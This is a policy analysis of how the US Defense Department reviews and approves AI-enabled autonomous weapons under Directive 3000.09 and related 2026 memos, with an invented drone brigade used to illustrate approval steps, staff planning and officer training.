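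The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that isn't a weapon. The Army therefore doesn't need approval under the directive for a camera drone or an agent that schedules supply trucks, however autonomous it is.

The cyber exclusion dates from 2012. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Horowitz, who then worked there, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion avoids duplicate reviews, but an agent that disables a radar by hacking it and a drone that bombs the same radar go through different approvals, even if one commander directs both.

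A less obvious gap concerns where one weapon system ends and another begins. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose unarmed drones find a tank, a planning agent chooses it as a target, and an artillery battery fires automatically at the agent's coordinates. Together they select and engage a target with no human involved, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system. But the office that buys the drones could classify them as unarmed, and the office that buys the guns could treat them as ordinary artillery.

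In such cases, the directive allows a service to ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members include lawyers, testers and representatives of the Joint Staff, whether a system needs senior approval. For an AI unit, the service should ask about the whole combination of sensors, software and guns.

### Senior review before development and before fielding

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development. In most programs, formal development starts after a preliminary design review.

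At this point the three officials are mainly reviewing a design and plans. They verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. They also examine the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the protections against failure and tampering, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.

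For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research and engineering chief, while the other two officials stay the same. By this stage, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Trained operators must find its controls easy to understand, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The officials also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

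The directive explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The officials are therefore not supposed to insist on a weapon that never makes mistakes. The directive does not give a number, so they have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the department bought it. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count. A brigade could therefore try out an autonomous weapon in an exercise before the second approval, but it couldn't take the weapon into combat without that approval, even if it called the weapon a prototype.

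A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. The directive does not specify who decides whether a change is that large. The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, so in practice the service probably makes the first judgment about its own update. This arrangement suits a missile that changes every few years better than an AI unit that may get new software every month. The approving officials could specify in writing which changes the service may make alone and which they must review.

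#### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles and ships with crews, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only objects such as missiles or drones, not people.
- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions.
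- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that disables a drone's radio.

The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption when it defends a crewed ship. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary approvals for buying military equipment, and the department is supposed to document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding.

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them for an "urgent military need". A waiver removes the senior review, but as the directive is worded, the system must still be designed to allow human judgment, and the service must still arrange a separate legal review. The directive does not define "urgent" or put a time limit on the waiver.

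Outsiders can't tell whether the senior review stops bad weapons or whether programs mostly avoid it by designing weapons to fit an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 reissue, calls the review "incredibly rigorous". But Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through it. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a defense official declined to discuss individual systems. The department was still saying little about specific weapons in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

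### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people take this wording to mean that a human must approve each attack. The 2023 reissue kept the directive's approach.

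A requirement for a human in the loop would apply only just before the weapon fires. The directive's standard also allows people to exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where to send a weapon, what it may attack and how long it may operate.

Suppose a brigade commander confirms that civilians have left a stretch of river, then allows armed drones to attack armored vehicles there for two hours. He never sees the individual targets, but he has thought carefully about the use of force. A supervisor who approves 40 targets an hour from small, blurred images is in the loop but may exercise less judgment than the commander.

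A judgment made in advance can become wrong when conditions change. In the second hour, a crew might climb out of its vehicle to surrender, or farmers might return with a tractor that the software mistakes for a tank. A person looking at the picture could notice this, but the commander made the decision before it happened. Advance judgment is therefore most reliable when the area is small, the time is short and few civilians are likely to appear, which is a good reason for the directive to require limits on time and place.

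The directive does not define "appropriate". That lets one policy cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts tanks, but makes a violation hard to prove. Campaigners want a stricter standard of "meaningful human control".

The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would make human judgment a legal requirement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, though the bill does not detail what that judgment would look like. It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill would mainly make the rules more durable, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

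### Legal review, safety review and network authorization

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs a legal review, whether or not it needs senior approval. The service that buys or modifies the weapon arranges the review, coordinating with the department's General Counsel if the weapon needs senior approval. The lawyers check the weapon against domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They generally consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can direct it at a military target.

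Whether an AI weapon can discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets may depend on the setting. Software that distinguishes tanks from trucks on an open plain may fail to do so in a town. The lawyers therefore need test results from the places where the Army intends to use the weapon, and they may have to limit their approval to those places. Their review covers only the weapon, so it does not settle who is responsible if a commander uses a lawful weapon unlawfully.

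The safety review follows a military standard, MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt people or damage equipment, rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and reduce the risk where they can. A drone, for example, might fall on friendly soldiers or catch fire while charging. An armed drone might also return with a munition still live or attack the wrong vehicle. Program officials can accept the smaller risks that remain, but more senior officials decide whether to accept larger ones.

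To join a military network, a system needs permission to connect and an "authority to operate," which an authorizing official grants after deciding that the cybersecurity risk is acceptable. For an AI unit, that official would have to consider the drones' radio links, the computers that run the model, and any tools or data the agent can reach. An enemy who gained access to the agent's tools could redirect the unit without compromising the drones themselves.

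The department has begun to write cybersecurity rules for AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, for teams that use AI to write software. A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security, and the team must record which models and versions it used. The instruction covers only software development, so it does not settle whether an agent may join a brigade's network. But if engineers used AI to write the unit's next update, a person would have to review and approve any AI-generated change to the code that halts a drone.

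### The overdue update

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The deadline passed on 3 September, and three months later the department still had not published an update, though it might have finished one. The White House also provided for a classified annex to NSPM-11.

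Under the memorandum, any update to the 2023 directive has to be consistent with the White House policy that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The directive already covers much of controllability by requiring that operators be able to understand a weapon's status and shut it down. Steerability goes further because it concerns a system's internal behavior. The directive's closest requirement is that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly.

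Steerability and controllability don't guarantee human judgment. Engineers could train a drone to pursue exactly the targets the Army wants, and a supervisor could have the means to halt it at any time, even if nobody thought about any particular attack. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't order the department to drop the existing standard, so an update could add steerability and controllability to that standard.

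The memorandum's definition of robustness could make approval harder. The White House defines it as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 2023 reviews focus on the conditions in which the department expects to use a weapon. If the update adopted this broader definition, testers might also have to show how a weapon designed for open country behaves in a town.

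People disagree about which way the policy is heading. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees caution in the memorandum because it calls for rigorous testing and limits surveillance. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, worried that it would weaken the rules. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, he pointed to its call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and argued that 90 days might be too short to analyze the risks to US troops (Gallego 2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that an earlier Pentagon order, which required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, implied that the department would reassess its own restraints. The memorandum supports both readings because it calls for speed and rigor without explaining which takes priority when they conflict.

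Gallego also argued that an adversary would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded autonomous weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians, because the host country might then restrict US access to its bases or airspace. This is a strong argument for testing weapons against deception, but a weaker one against the 90-day deadline, which applied to writing a policy. Weapons would still have needed their own reviews. Because the deadline was missed, a program that starts now has to design a weapon to the 2023 criteria without knowing whether the officials who review it will still use them.

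### The new targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg described the revision in a June report, which NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

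A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The two positions are compatible if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the official's promise of "always" goes further than the department's written policy. Directive 3000.09 lets the department field weapons that select their own targets, and a statement to a reporter does not change that. People could also disagree about which decisions the word "critical" covers.

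The doctrine is more cautious about current use of AI than its predictions suggest. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and states that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It says AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

The doctrine can't approve a weapon. A brigade that planned an operation in which AI initiated attacks would still need a weapon that had passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09. But the doctrine may influence which weapons the services request, because planners who expect autonomous systems will probably start asking for them.

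### A faster path for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons and sensors. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also use earlier approvals and test results from other parts of the government. If tests show low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals so that troops can use the system while the longer-term paperwork continues.

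The memo also calls for a single department-wide process for authority to operate and connect. The department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the aim is to cut approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks. It also says the memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these systems.

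The best argument for the memo is that delay can also kill people. People may blame an official for an accident after he approves a faulty weapon, but they rarely blame one whose slow review left a base undefended. Hegseth made that second risk visible in the memo's corrected version of 5 November by ordering officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's work against small drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Reusing earlier reviews also makes sense when several bases want the same jammer for the same purpose.

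But the memo may push officials too far in the other direction. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while the published accounts describe no similar duty for someone who approves one, so an official with doubts might find it easier to approve. Requiring a short written reason for approvals too would make the incentives more even. Under the corrected memo, completed legal reviews also go through the task force's legal advisor to the Office of the General Counsel. That route is awkward because the task force's job is to get counter-drone systems into use.

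Recent evidence suggests some AI projects would not be ready for quick approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. By February, the division that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions.

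The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The GAO did not test whether faster reviews lead to more accidents. Still, the quality of a ten-day legal review is limited by the information the lawyers receive, and a project without a monitoring plan probably will not have given them enough.

The memo's approach would be harder to apply to an AI unit that attacks ground forces. Many counter-drone weapons can already qualify for an exemption from senior review because they defend bases, target objects and operate under human supervision. A jammer also raises fewer legal uncertainties than software that chooses among vehicles with people inside. Before reusing a safety review for an AI unit, the department would have to decide when a new model version counts as a material change.

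### Approving the invented unit twice

Suppose first that the 24 drones carry only cameras. Army officials classify the unit as unarmed, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply. The unit needs no senior approval and no weapons legal review, though lawyers may check the rules on collecting intelligence. Safety officials assess the risks of crashes, battery fires and collisions with helicopters. An authorizing official decides whether the planning agent can connect to the brigade's network. The unit still counts as unarmed if it reports a tank and an artillery officer decides to fire at the tank.

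The brigade then asks to arm 12 of the drones so they can attack vehicles at the ford. In one design, a supervisor selects every target and the agent only chooses which drone to send. This makes the armed unit a semi-autonomous weapon. It needs a legal review and a new safety review, but it can skip senior review if the Army documents that the unit has no autonomous mode.

The brigade commander may object that the enemy will jam the radios during a river crossing, when the supervisors most need to select targets, and ask for a second mode in which the agent selects armored vehicles near the ford by itself. Adding this mode requires the full senior review, even if the supervisors intend to leave it off most of the time. The exemptions don't apply, because attacking a force as it crosses a river is not local defense of a base, a crew or the drones themselves.

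| Step | Who decides | Cameras only | Armed, supervisor selects targets | Armed, agent can select targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The Army, with advice from the working group if it asks | Outside the directive | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Not needed | Not needed; Army documents the exemption | Needed from all three |
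| Approval before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman | Not needed | Not needed; Army documents the exemption again | Needed from all three |
| Weapons legal review | Army lawyers, with the General Counsel for senior reviews | Not needed | Needed | Needed, with a preliminary review before development |
| Safety review | Army program and safety officials | Flight and battery hazards | Adds munitions and attacks on the wrong target | Adds errors in the agent's choice of targets |
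| Network authorization | Authorizing official | Needed | Needed again for the weapon controls | Needed again for the weapon controls |

A sensible request for the autonomous mode would be narrow. The Army could ask for approval to attack armored vehicles along three kilometers of riverbank for up to two hours. The drones would break off an attack if the vehicle left that area. The Army would have to show how the agent performs at night, in fog, against decoys and when a supervisor can no longer reach it.

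The approval would also limit how the brigade could use the unit later. If the brigade moved from the river to a city, the approval would probably not cover the new surroundings, and the Army would then need another senior review before the agent could select targets there. Until then, the supervisors could keep selecting targets themselves only if the legal and safety reviews of that mode had also covered fighting in a city.

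## Preparing staff officers and middle managers

After officials approve an AI unit, a brigade's staff still has to work out how to use it. Staff officers turn a commander's decisions into orders, timetables and radio plans, and they warn the commander when a plan won't work. This work falls mainly to middle managers: the majors through colonels, senior sergeants and mid-grade civilians who run staffs and programs between senior leaders and fighting units. A good operations officer knows how far an infantry company can march before it needs rest, but she may not know the equivalent facts about a planning agent.

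### What an AI unit requires of a staff

The staff has to match the unit to missions it can do. Suppose testers have shown that the invented unit of 24 drones can spot vehicles on an open riverbank, and the brigade now wants to know whether soldiers are hiding in a nearby village. The drones would use the same cameras, but finding hidden soldiers is a different task that the tests didn't cover.

The planning agent also needs a way to communicate, a current map, the positions of friendly troops and a list of what to report. If the enemy has laid a pontoon bridge since someone last updated the map, the agent may leave that stretch of river unwatched. The drones' video uses the same radio links as artillery requests, so someone has to decide which gets through when there isn't room for both.

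Even simple planning figures are easy to get wrong. Suppose each drone can fly for 40 minutes and then needs 80 minutes to recharge. Each drone spends a third of its time in the air, so 24 drones can keep eight aloft. If each flight includes ten minutes of travel to the river and back, only six are watching the river at any moment. This rotation requires 16 chargers. With only 12, the number of drones watching the river falls to four or five.

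The staff must also keep the drones clear of friendly helicopters, artillery shells, jammers, and soldiers who shoot at any drone they don't recognize. For crewed aircraft, staffs reserve blocks of airspace by time and height. An agent that reassigns drones by itself could send one through a block that someone else has reserved. The staff therefore has to tell the agent which blocks are off limits and update that list whenever the artillery moves.

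A staff officer's least comfortable duty is telling the commander what the unit can't do. An hour before a colonel plans to rely on new drones, a major may have to tell him that nobody has tested them in fog.

The table gives one decision for each part of the invented unit's brigade staff. An experienced officer could look for the signs in the last column when reading a draft plan.

| Staff function | Decision | Knowledge needed | Sign that it is missing |
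|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Where the drones should look and what they should report | What the vision software has trained on, and how weather and decoys affect it | The section treats "no crossing detected" as proof that nobody crossed |
| Operations | Which missions to assign and where the drones may fly | Which tasks and conditions testers have covered; where other forces will be | The order tells the unit to "support the defense" without an area or a time limit |
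| Logistics | How many drones the brigade can keep on task | Flight time, charging time, spare parts | The plan assumes that all 24 fly at once |
| Communications | Which data go over which link | What the agent needs from the network and what it does without it | Nobody can explain what the drones will do when the enemy jams them |
| Legal | Whether the mission fits the existing approvals | Which software version, weapons and places the approvals cover | The lawyer clears the order without asking which version is installed |

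None of these decisions requires an officer to build a model. Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Trusting AI*, an Army War College study, after two years of observing how the XVIII Airborne Corps added AI to its targeting. They point out that not everyone in an air force needs to fly, but they think nearly everyone in the military will need some understanding of AI and data. An officer has to know the setting in which the AI works, what she is trusting it to do, and how it takes in information and gives results. For example, software that learned to recognize tanks from desert photographs will probably make mistakes when snow partly covers a tank. An intelligence officer who knows this will ask where the training images came from before she relies on the software in winter.

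### Is knowledge thinnest in the middle?

In *How to Ensure the Success of Military Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Harrison describes junior service members who quickly adopt AI tools and senior leaders who focus on policy and procurement. He leaves out the people in between, so a reader could easily conclude that majors and colonels neither use the tools nor shape the policy. Harrison runs a venture capital firm that invests in national security technology, and his article is commentary without data.

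The conclusion is plausible, because today's lieutenant colonels learned to plan before generative AI existed and have little free time to relearn how. But the opposite is just as easy to argue. Planning is mostly reading, comparing and writing, which generative AI does well, so a staff major may have more reason to use it than a lieutenant in the field.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department had defined AI work roles, meaning sets of tasks and the skills they require, but had not made any office responsible for entering those roles in personnel records or set a deadline for doing so. As GAO explains, military personnel records usually show a person's primary occupation. An infantry major who had taught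 herself to plan with drones, for example, would still be listed as an infantry major.

GAO reached this finding by reviewing documents and interviewing officials from the services and six defense organizations that work on AI. It cautions that the six organizations do not represent the whole department. Still, the central finding doesn't depend much on the sample, because the department hasn't coded its AI workforce and so can't count it or sort it by rank.

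In August 2024 the department told GAO that it would code the roles by September 2026 and complete other steps by the end of March 2027, but that it needed more money to carry out all of GAO's recommendations. It had sent no further information by September 2025. A later GAO audit, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations. These include making someone responsible for identifying the AI workforce and setting a timeline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

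The October audit also included the survey of officials on 10 AI projects. Six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, KJZZ reports, and officials said better access to expertise would help them use AI responsibly. Many of these officials are probably middle managers, since they run projects, but surveying them can't show whether generals or lieutenants know more than they do.

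The audits therefore support only the narrower claim that some of the people who run AI projects lack expertise they say they need, and that the department does not know where its expertise is. Harrison's suggestion that the middle ranks know least is still unproven.

A better reason to train them early is the harm their mistakes can do. A lieutenant who misunderstands a drone may lose it, but a major who misunderstands the whole unit can write a plan that leaves a river crossing open, and every company behind the river will rely on that plan.

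### What 1.5 million users can show

GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon personnel access to commercial generative AI, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to Nichols. He also mentions a recruiting-style poster at the Pentagon that reads "I want YOU to use AI." ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* attributes the user figure to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who said the platform started with 80,000 users in December 2025. The department employs about 3.5 million people, so roughly two in five had used the platform by June 2026.

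As an example of the platform's value, Michael said that a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time could take five with AI, according to Fortune (2026). The saving would matter because the number of reports Congress requires from the department grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. But this is one official's estimate for one kind of task. The number of users is also a weak measure of skill, since it includes both an officer who plans an exercise with the platform and one who asks it to shorten an email.

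Drafting a report with a chatbot does little to prepare an officer for directing an AI unit. She can read the draft, notice a wrong figure and ask for another version before anyone in Congress sees it. When she directs drones, she may lose contact before a mistake appears, so she has to anticipate how they might misunderstand her instructions, which she rarely needs to do with a chatbot.

Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* that decades of internet use have given military staff a different bad habit, a "search-engine mindset" in which they type one question, take the answer and give up on the tool if the answer is poor. They want staff to refine the results over several rounds, as planners already do with a draft plan. This is sensible advice for work at headquarters before a mission, but the supervisors may get only one round once the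 drones are over the river and the enemy is jamming the radios.

Silver and colleagues support their case for more training with research in which trained AI users completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster than people without AI. Performance rose by 43 percent among those who started below average and by 17 percent among those who started above average. Untrained users did worse when they applied AI to tasks beyond its abilities. The figures appear to come from a 2023 experiment with management consultants, so they are better evidence about writing staff papers than about command.

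GenAI.mil may still help a little, because someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a regulation has learned that a fluent answer can be false, and that lesson also applies to a planning agent.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how military planners behave with AI, from two events at the Army War College in July 2025.

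On 18 July, participants in a course for theater army staffs, which plan Army operations across a region, played a game about the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had learned in earlier experiments. As soon as the organizers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

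Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players realized this 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call this effect anchoring, in which people's later thinking stays close to the first suggestion. They judge that it delayed the team's corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

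The other event, on 1 July, was a crisis exercise for Army strategists in their basic course, who had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But they never considered Taiwan, and it never came up in Donovan's responses. The lead facilitator noticed the omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this that generative AI extends patterns from its training data and cannot reason abductively, by which they mean making inferences about problems that have no precedent. Command in war depends on such inferences, so in their view no amount of prompting would make up for the deficit.

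The exercise doesn't support such a general claim. The connection between Chinese aggression and Taiwan has clear precedent, and the students, who can presumably reason abductively, missed it too. The exercise does show that a tool brought in to widen a group's thinking failed to do so on that occasion. It is also weak evidence against the anchoring result, because these students moved well away from the machine's first answer.

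The game about the Pacific is more useful for preparing staffs because its players were learning the kind of work that middle managers do. But the evidence comes from one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf describe it as "anecdotal and experiential". Human staffs also overlook shortages, so several teams would have to play the same game with and without Donovan to show how often an AI plan misleads a staff that would otherwise have planned well.

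The model's age also matters, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and a late-2026 model might well have identified the missing resources. Wilcox and Metcalf report that an earlier experiment with US Army North found language models unreliable at calculation, geographic reasoning and long-term memory, but they acknowledge that the technology has since advanced. Deference like the player's may persist even as the software improves, because a staff gets less practice at catching errors when they are rare.

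One remedy is to have the staff write down their own estimate before anyone looks at the AI's. Silver and colleagues describe an arrangement they call aggregation, in which people and AI reach separate judgments that someone then combines. In the invented brigade, the intelligence officer would mark the likeliest crossing points on her map, the planning agent would mark its own, and the commander would ask about the points where the two maps differ. This would take a few extra minutes, which a staff under attack might not have.

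### Knowledge, incentives, authority or time

If the brigade's operations officer took an excellent course on AI units and still left the drones out of her next plan, ignorance would no longer explain the omission.

Silver and colleagues offer a way to look for other causes. They are four serving officers, between the ranks of major and colonel or its Navy equivalent, writing in the journal of the National Defense University. The argument is theirs and not the university's policy. They adapt the Star Model, which the management scholar Jay Galbraith introduced in 1977, to examine five connected parts of an organization:

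- People: the skills and habits of the workforce.
- Structure: who holds the power to make which decisions.
- Processes: how information reaches the people who decide.
- Incentives: what motivates people to work toward the organization's goals.
- Leadership and management: how leaders set direction and priorities.

A change in one part can fail because another part hasn't changed. If the invented brigade trains its operations officer, but the division above it insists on approving every flight, she will learn to leave the drones out of her plans because they always arrive late. Moving the decision down to the brigade would fix this, and Silver and colleagues generally favor placing AI tools wherever people make the decisions. They studied tools that help people decide, and they set aside questions of trust, so the model is a useful checklist for an AI unit but hasn't been proven on one. It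 also doesn't measure which of the five parts matters most.

Incentives could well keep middle managers from using AI units. If an operations officer sends out drones and one hits a helicopter, investigators will ask why she sent them, but nobody is likely to question her for using scouts instead, as brigades always have. A knowledgeable officer might be even more reluctant, because she can think of more ways for a drone flight to go wrong.

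The evidence for confusion about authority is firmer. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reports. The department's working council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and GAO found that it still had no charter after it resumed. Officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have helped with. The status of the department's principles for responsible AI is also uncertain. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that they appear in a memo and not in a department instruction. A program manager who fully understands the principles could still decide to put her deadline first.

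Some middle managers may lack time to learn AI tools. The department cut its civilian workforce by about 10 percent in 2025, more than the 5 to 8 percent it had planned, according to MeriTalk. ChatAI describes a defense official who told a short-staffed team to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can" on a report for Congress. A team like that may be using AI because of the staff shortage, which also leaves it little time to learn the tool properly.

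The evidence that officials lack knowledge comes mostly from their own accounts. Besides the October survey, GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including Defense, who named access to subject matter experts as a challenge in buying AI. These answers deserve some caution, because it is more comfortable for an official to ask for an expert than to admit ignoring a guideline.

All four causes probably contribute, but the published evidence isn't enough to rank them. The department could learn more from a small trial with three groups of brigades. The first would receive staff training, the second written authority to plan flights without the division's approval, and the third both. The department would then compare how often and how well each group used its AI units. If training helped only the staffs that also had the authority, more courses alone would waste money.

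### Comparing the remedies

Schooling reaches the most people. In NSPM-11, the White House told the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to develop and implement an AI for National Security Curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The curriculum is meant to train "relevant personnel" to use AI systems within official guidance and to keep them up to date on the newest AI.

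Keeping that knowledge current is a good requirement, because a course from 2024 would now mislead people about what AI can do. But the memorandum doesn't define "relevant personnel". A logistics major who has never worked with drones might not seem relevant until her brigade receives an AI unit. A curriculum for all the national security agencies will also have to be general, so it can explain why a model may fail in unfamiliar conditions but not which conditions are unfamiliar to a particular brigade's agent.

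Specialists could fill in that detail. Pfaff and colleagues recommended new skill identifiers (codes that mark a person's expertise in Army records), a technology corps, and more flexible rules on which positions a unit may have. Skill identifiers look cheapest, and they would partly solve the problem GAO raised of a workforce that can't be identified. Project Agincourt's plan to direct the services on robotics career fields goes further, since a career field can give specialists a path to promotion. Vincent reports that the project's chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief who previously led the development of uncrewed systems. His appointment suggests that the project's leaders value this experience in a senior enlisted member, though it doesn't establish a career path for others.

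Relying on specialists can stop everyone else from learning. If only one captain understands the drones, the brigade loses that understanding when she goes on leave. Pfaff and colleagues also warn against leaving AI to a few experts, because it changes familiar work such as targeting for everyone involved.

Exercises let a staff discover its own mistakes. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to make AI models fail in training before using them in operations. They also advise a staff that begins to lose its understanding of the plan to stop and work without AI. In the invented brigade, trainers could give the agent an outdated map or jam the radios, then see whether the staff notices. Harrison similarly urges senior leaders to spend time in the field with the junior officers and sergeants who use AI systems. His advice is reasonable, but it would bring generals together with lieutenants and again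 leave out majors.

Exercises have the best evidence, though it is modest. The War College team found the flaw in its plan within half an hour, without anyone being hurt. A written test might never have revealed that a trained officer would defer to a plan he already knew was flawed.

Nichols makes a larger proposal, which is to find about half a dozen officers who understand both AI agents and command, and give each an AI unit with real missions for a year. Each unit would have ten humans: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. The lawyer would shape the unit's authorities and limits before each mission, and the noncommissioned officers would turn the commander's intent into standards and carry out the missions. Agents would do the rest of the unit's work.

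A lawyer who joins the planning early, instead of receiving a finished order an hour before the mission starts, can help change the mission before it becomes unlawful. The technical officer gives the commander someone to ask who doesn't work for the supplier. This matters because, as Pfaff and colleagues observed, suppliers are more involved in operating and maintaining AI systems than they were with earlier equipment.

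The proposal would also be expensive to staff. Half of the ten people would probably be officers, and a brigade can't spare a lawyer for every AI unit. It also wouldn't improve the staff above the unit, so ten experts could run their agents well and still get the wrong missions from the brigade's operations section. Nichols has tested his ideas only in his basement, so the pilots would have to provide the evidence. He would have them record the model versions, orders, agent taskings and human interventions, and would evaluate how they handle communications failures and costs. Giving some of the same missions to ordinary units would make the results much easier to interpret.

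A brigade that expects an AI unit next year should probably run an exercise first to find out where its staff is weak, then add one or two specialists, and then arrange courses in the weak areas. The department as a whole has to follow a different order, because it can start a curriculum now but will need years to build a career field for such specialists.

### Staffing the invented brigade headquarters

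The invented unit has four supervisors, fewer than half of the people Nichols would assign, so its brigade headquarters has to supply the rest of the expertise. Suppose the brigade may add two people and puts an AI planning officer, a captain or major, in the operations section and a technical warrant officer in the communications section. The planning officer keeps a list of what the unit can do and under which conditions. The warrant officer installs new software versions when the commander accepts them, and she tells the rest of the staff what has changed.

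The other sections use people they already have. An intelligence sergeant learns how the vision software fails, a logistics sergeant tracks batteries and chargers, and the brigade's lawyer keeps a one-page summary of the unit's approvals. Each of them trains with the four supervisors for a week before the brigade deploys. On one day of that training, the trainers secretly give the agent bad data.

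One afternoon the brigade commander asks the unit to watch a second crossing downstream, starting at dusk. The logistics sergeant works out that flying there and back takes 20 of a drone's 40 minutes of flight time. If the brigade splits the 24 drones evenly, three will be over the ford at any moment and two over the new crossing. The warrant officer then finds that a hill blocks the radio link, so one drone must always be in the air to relay signals. Because each drone spends two-thirds of its time charging, the relay needs at least three drones. Taking those from the downstream group leaves one or two drones over the new crossing at any moment.

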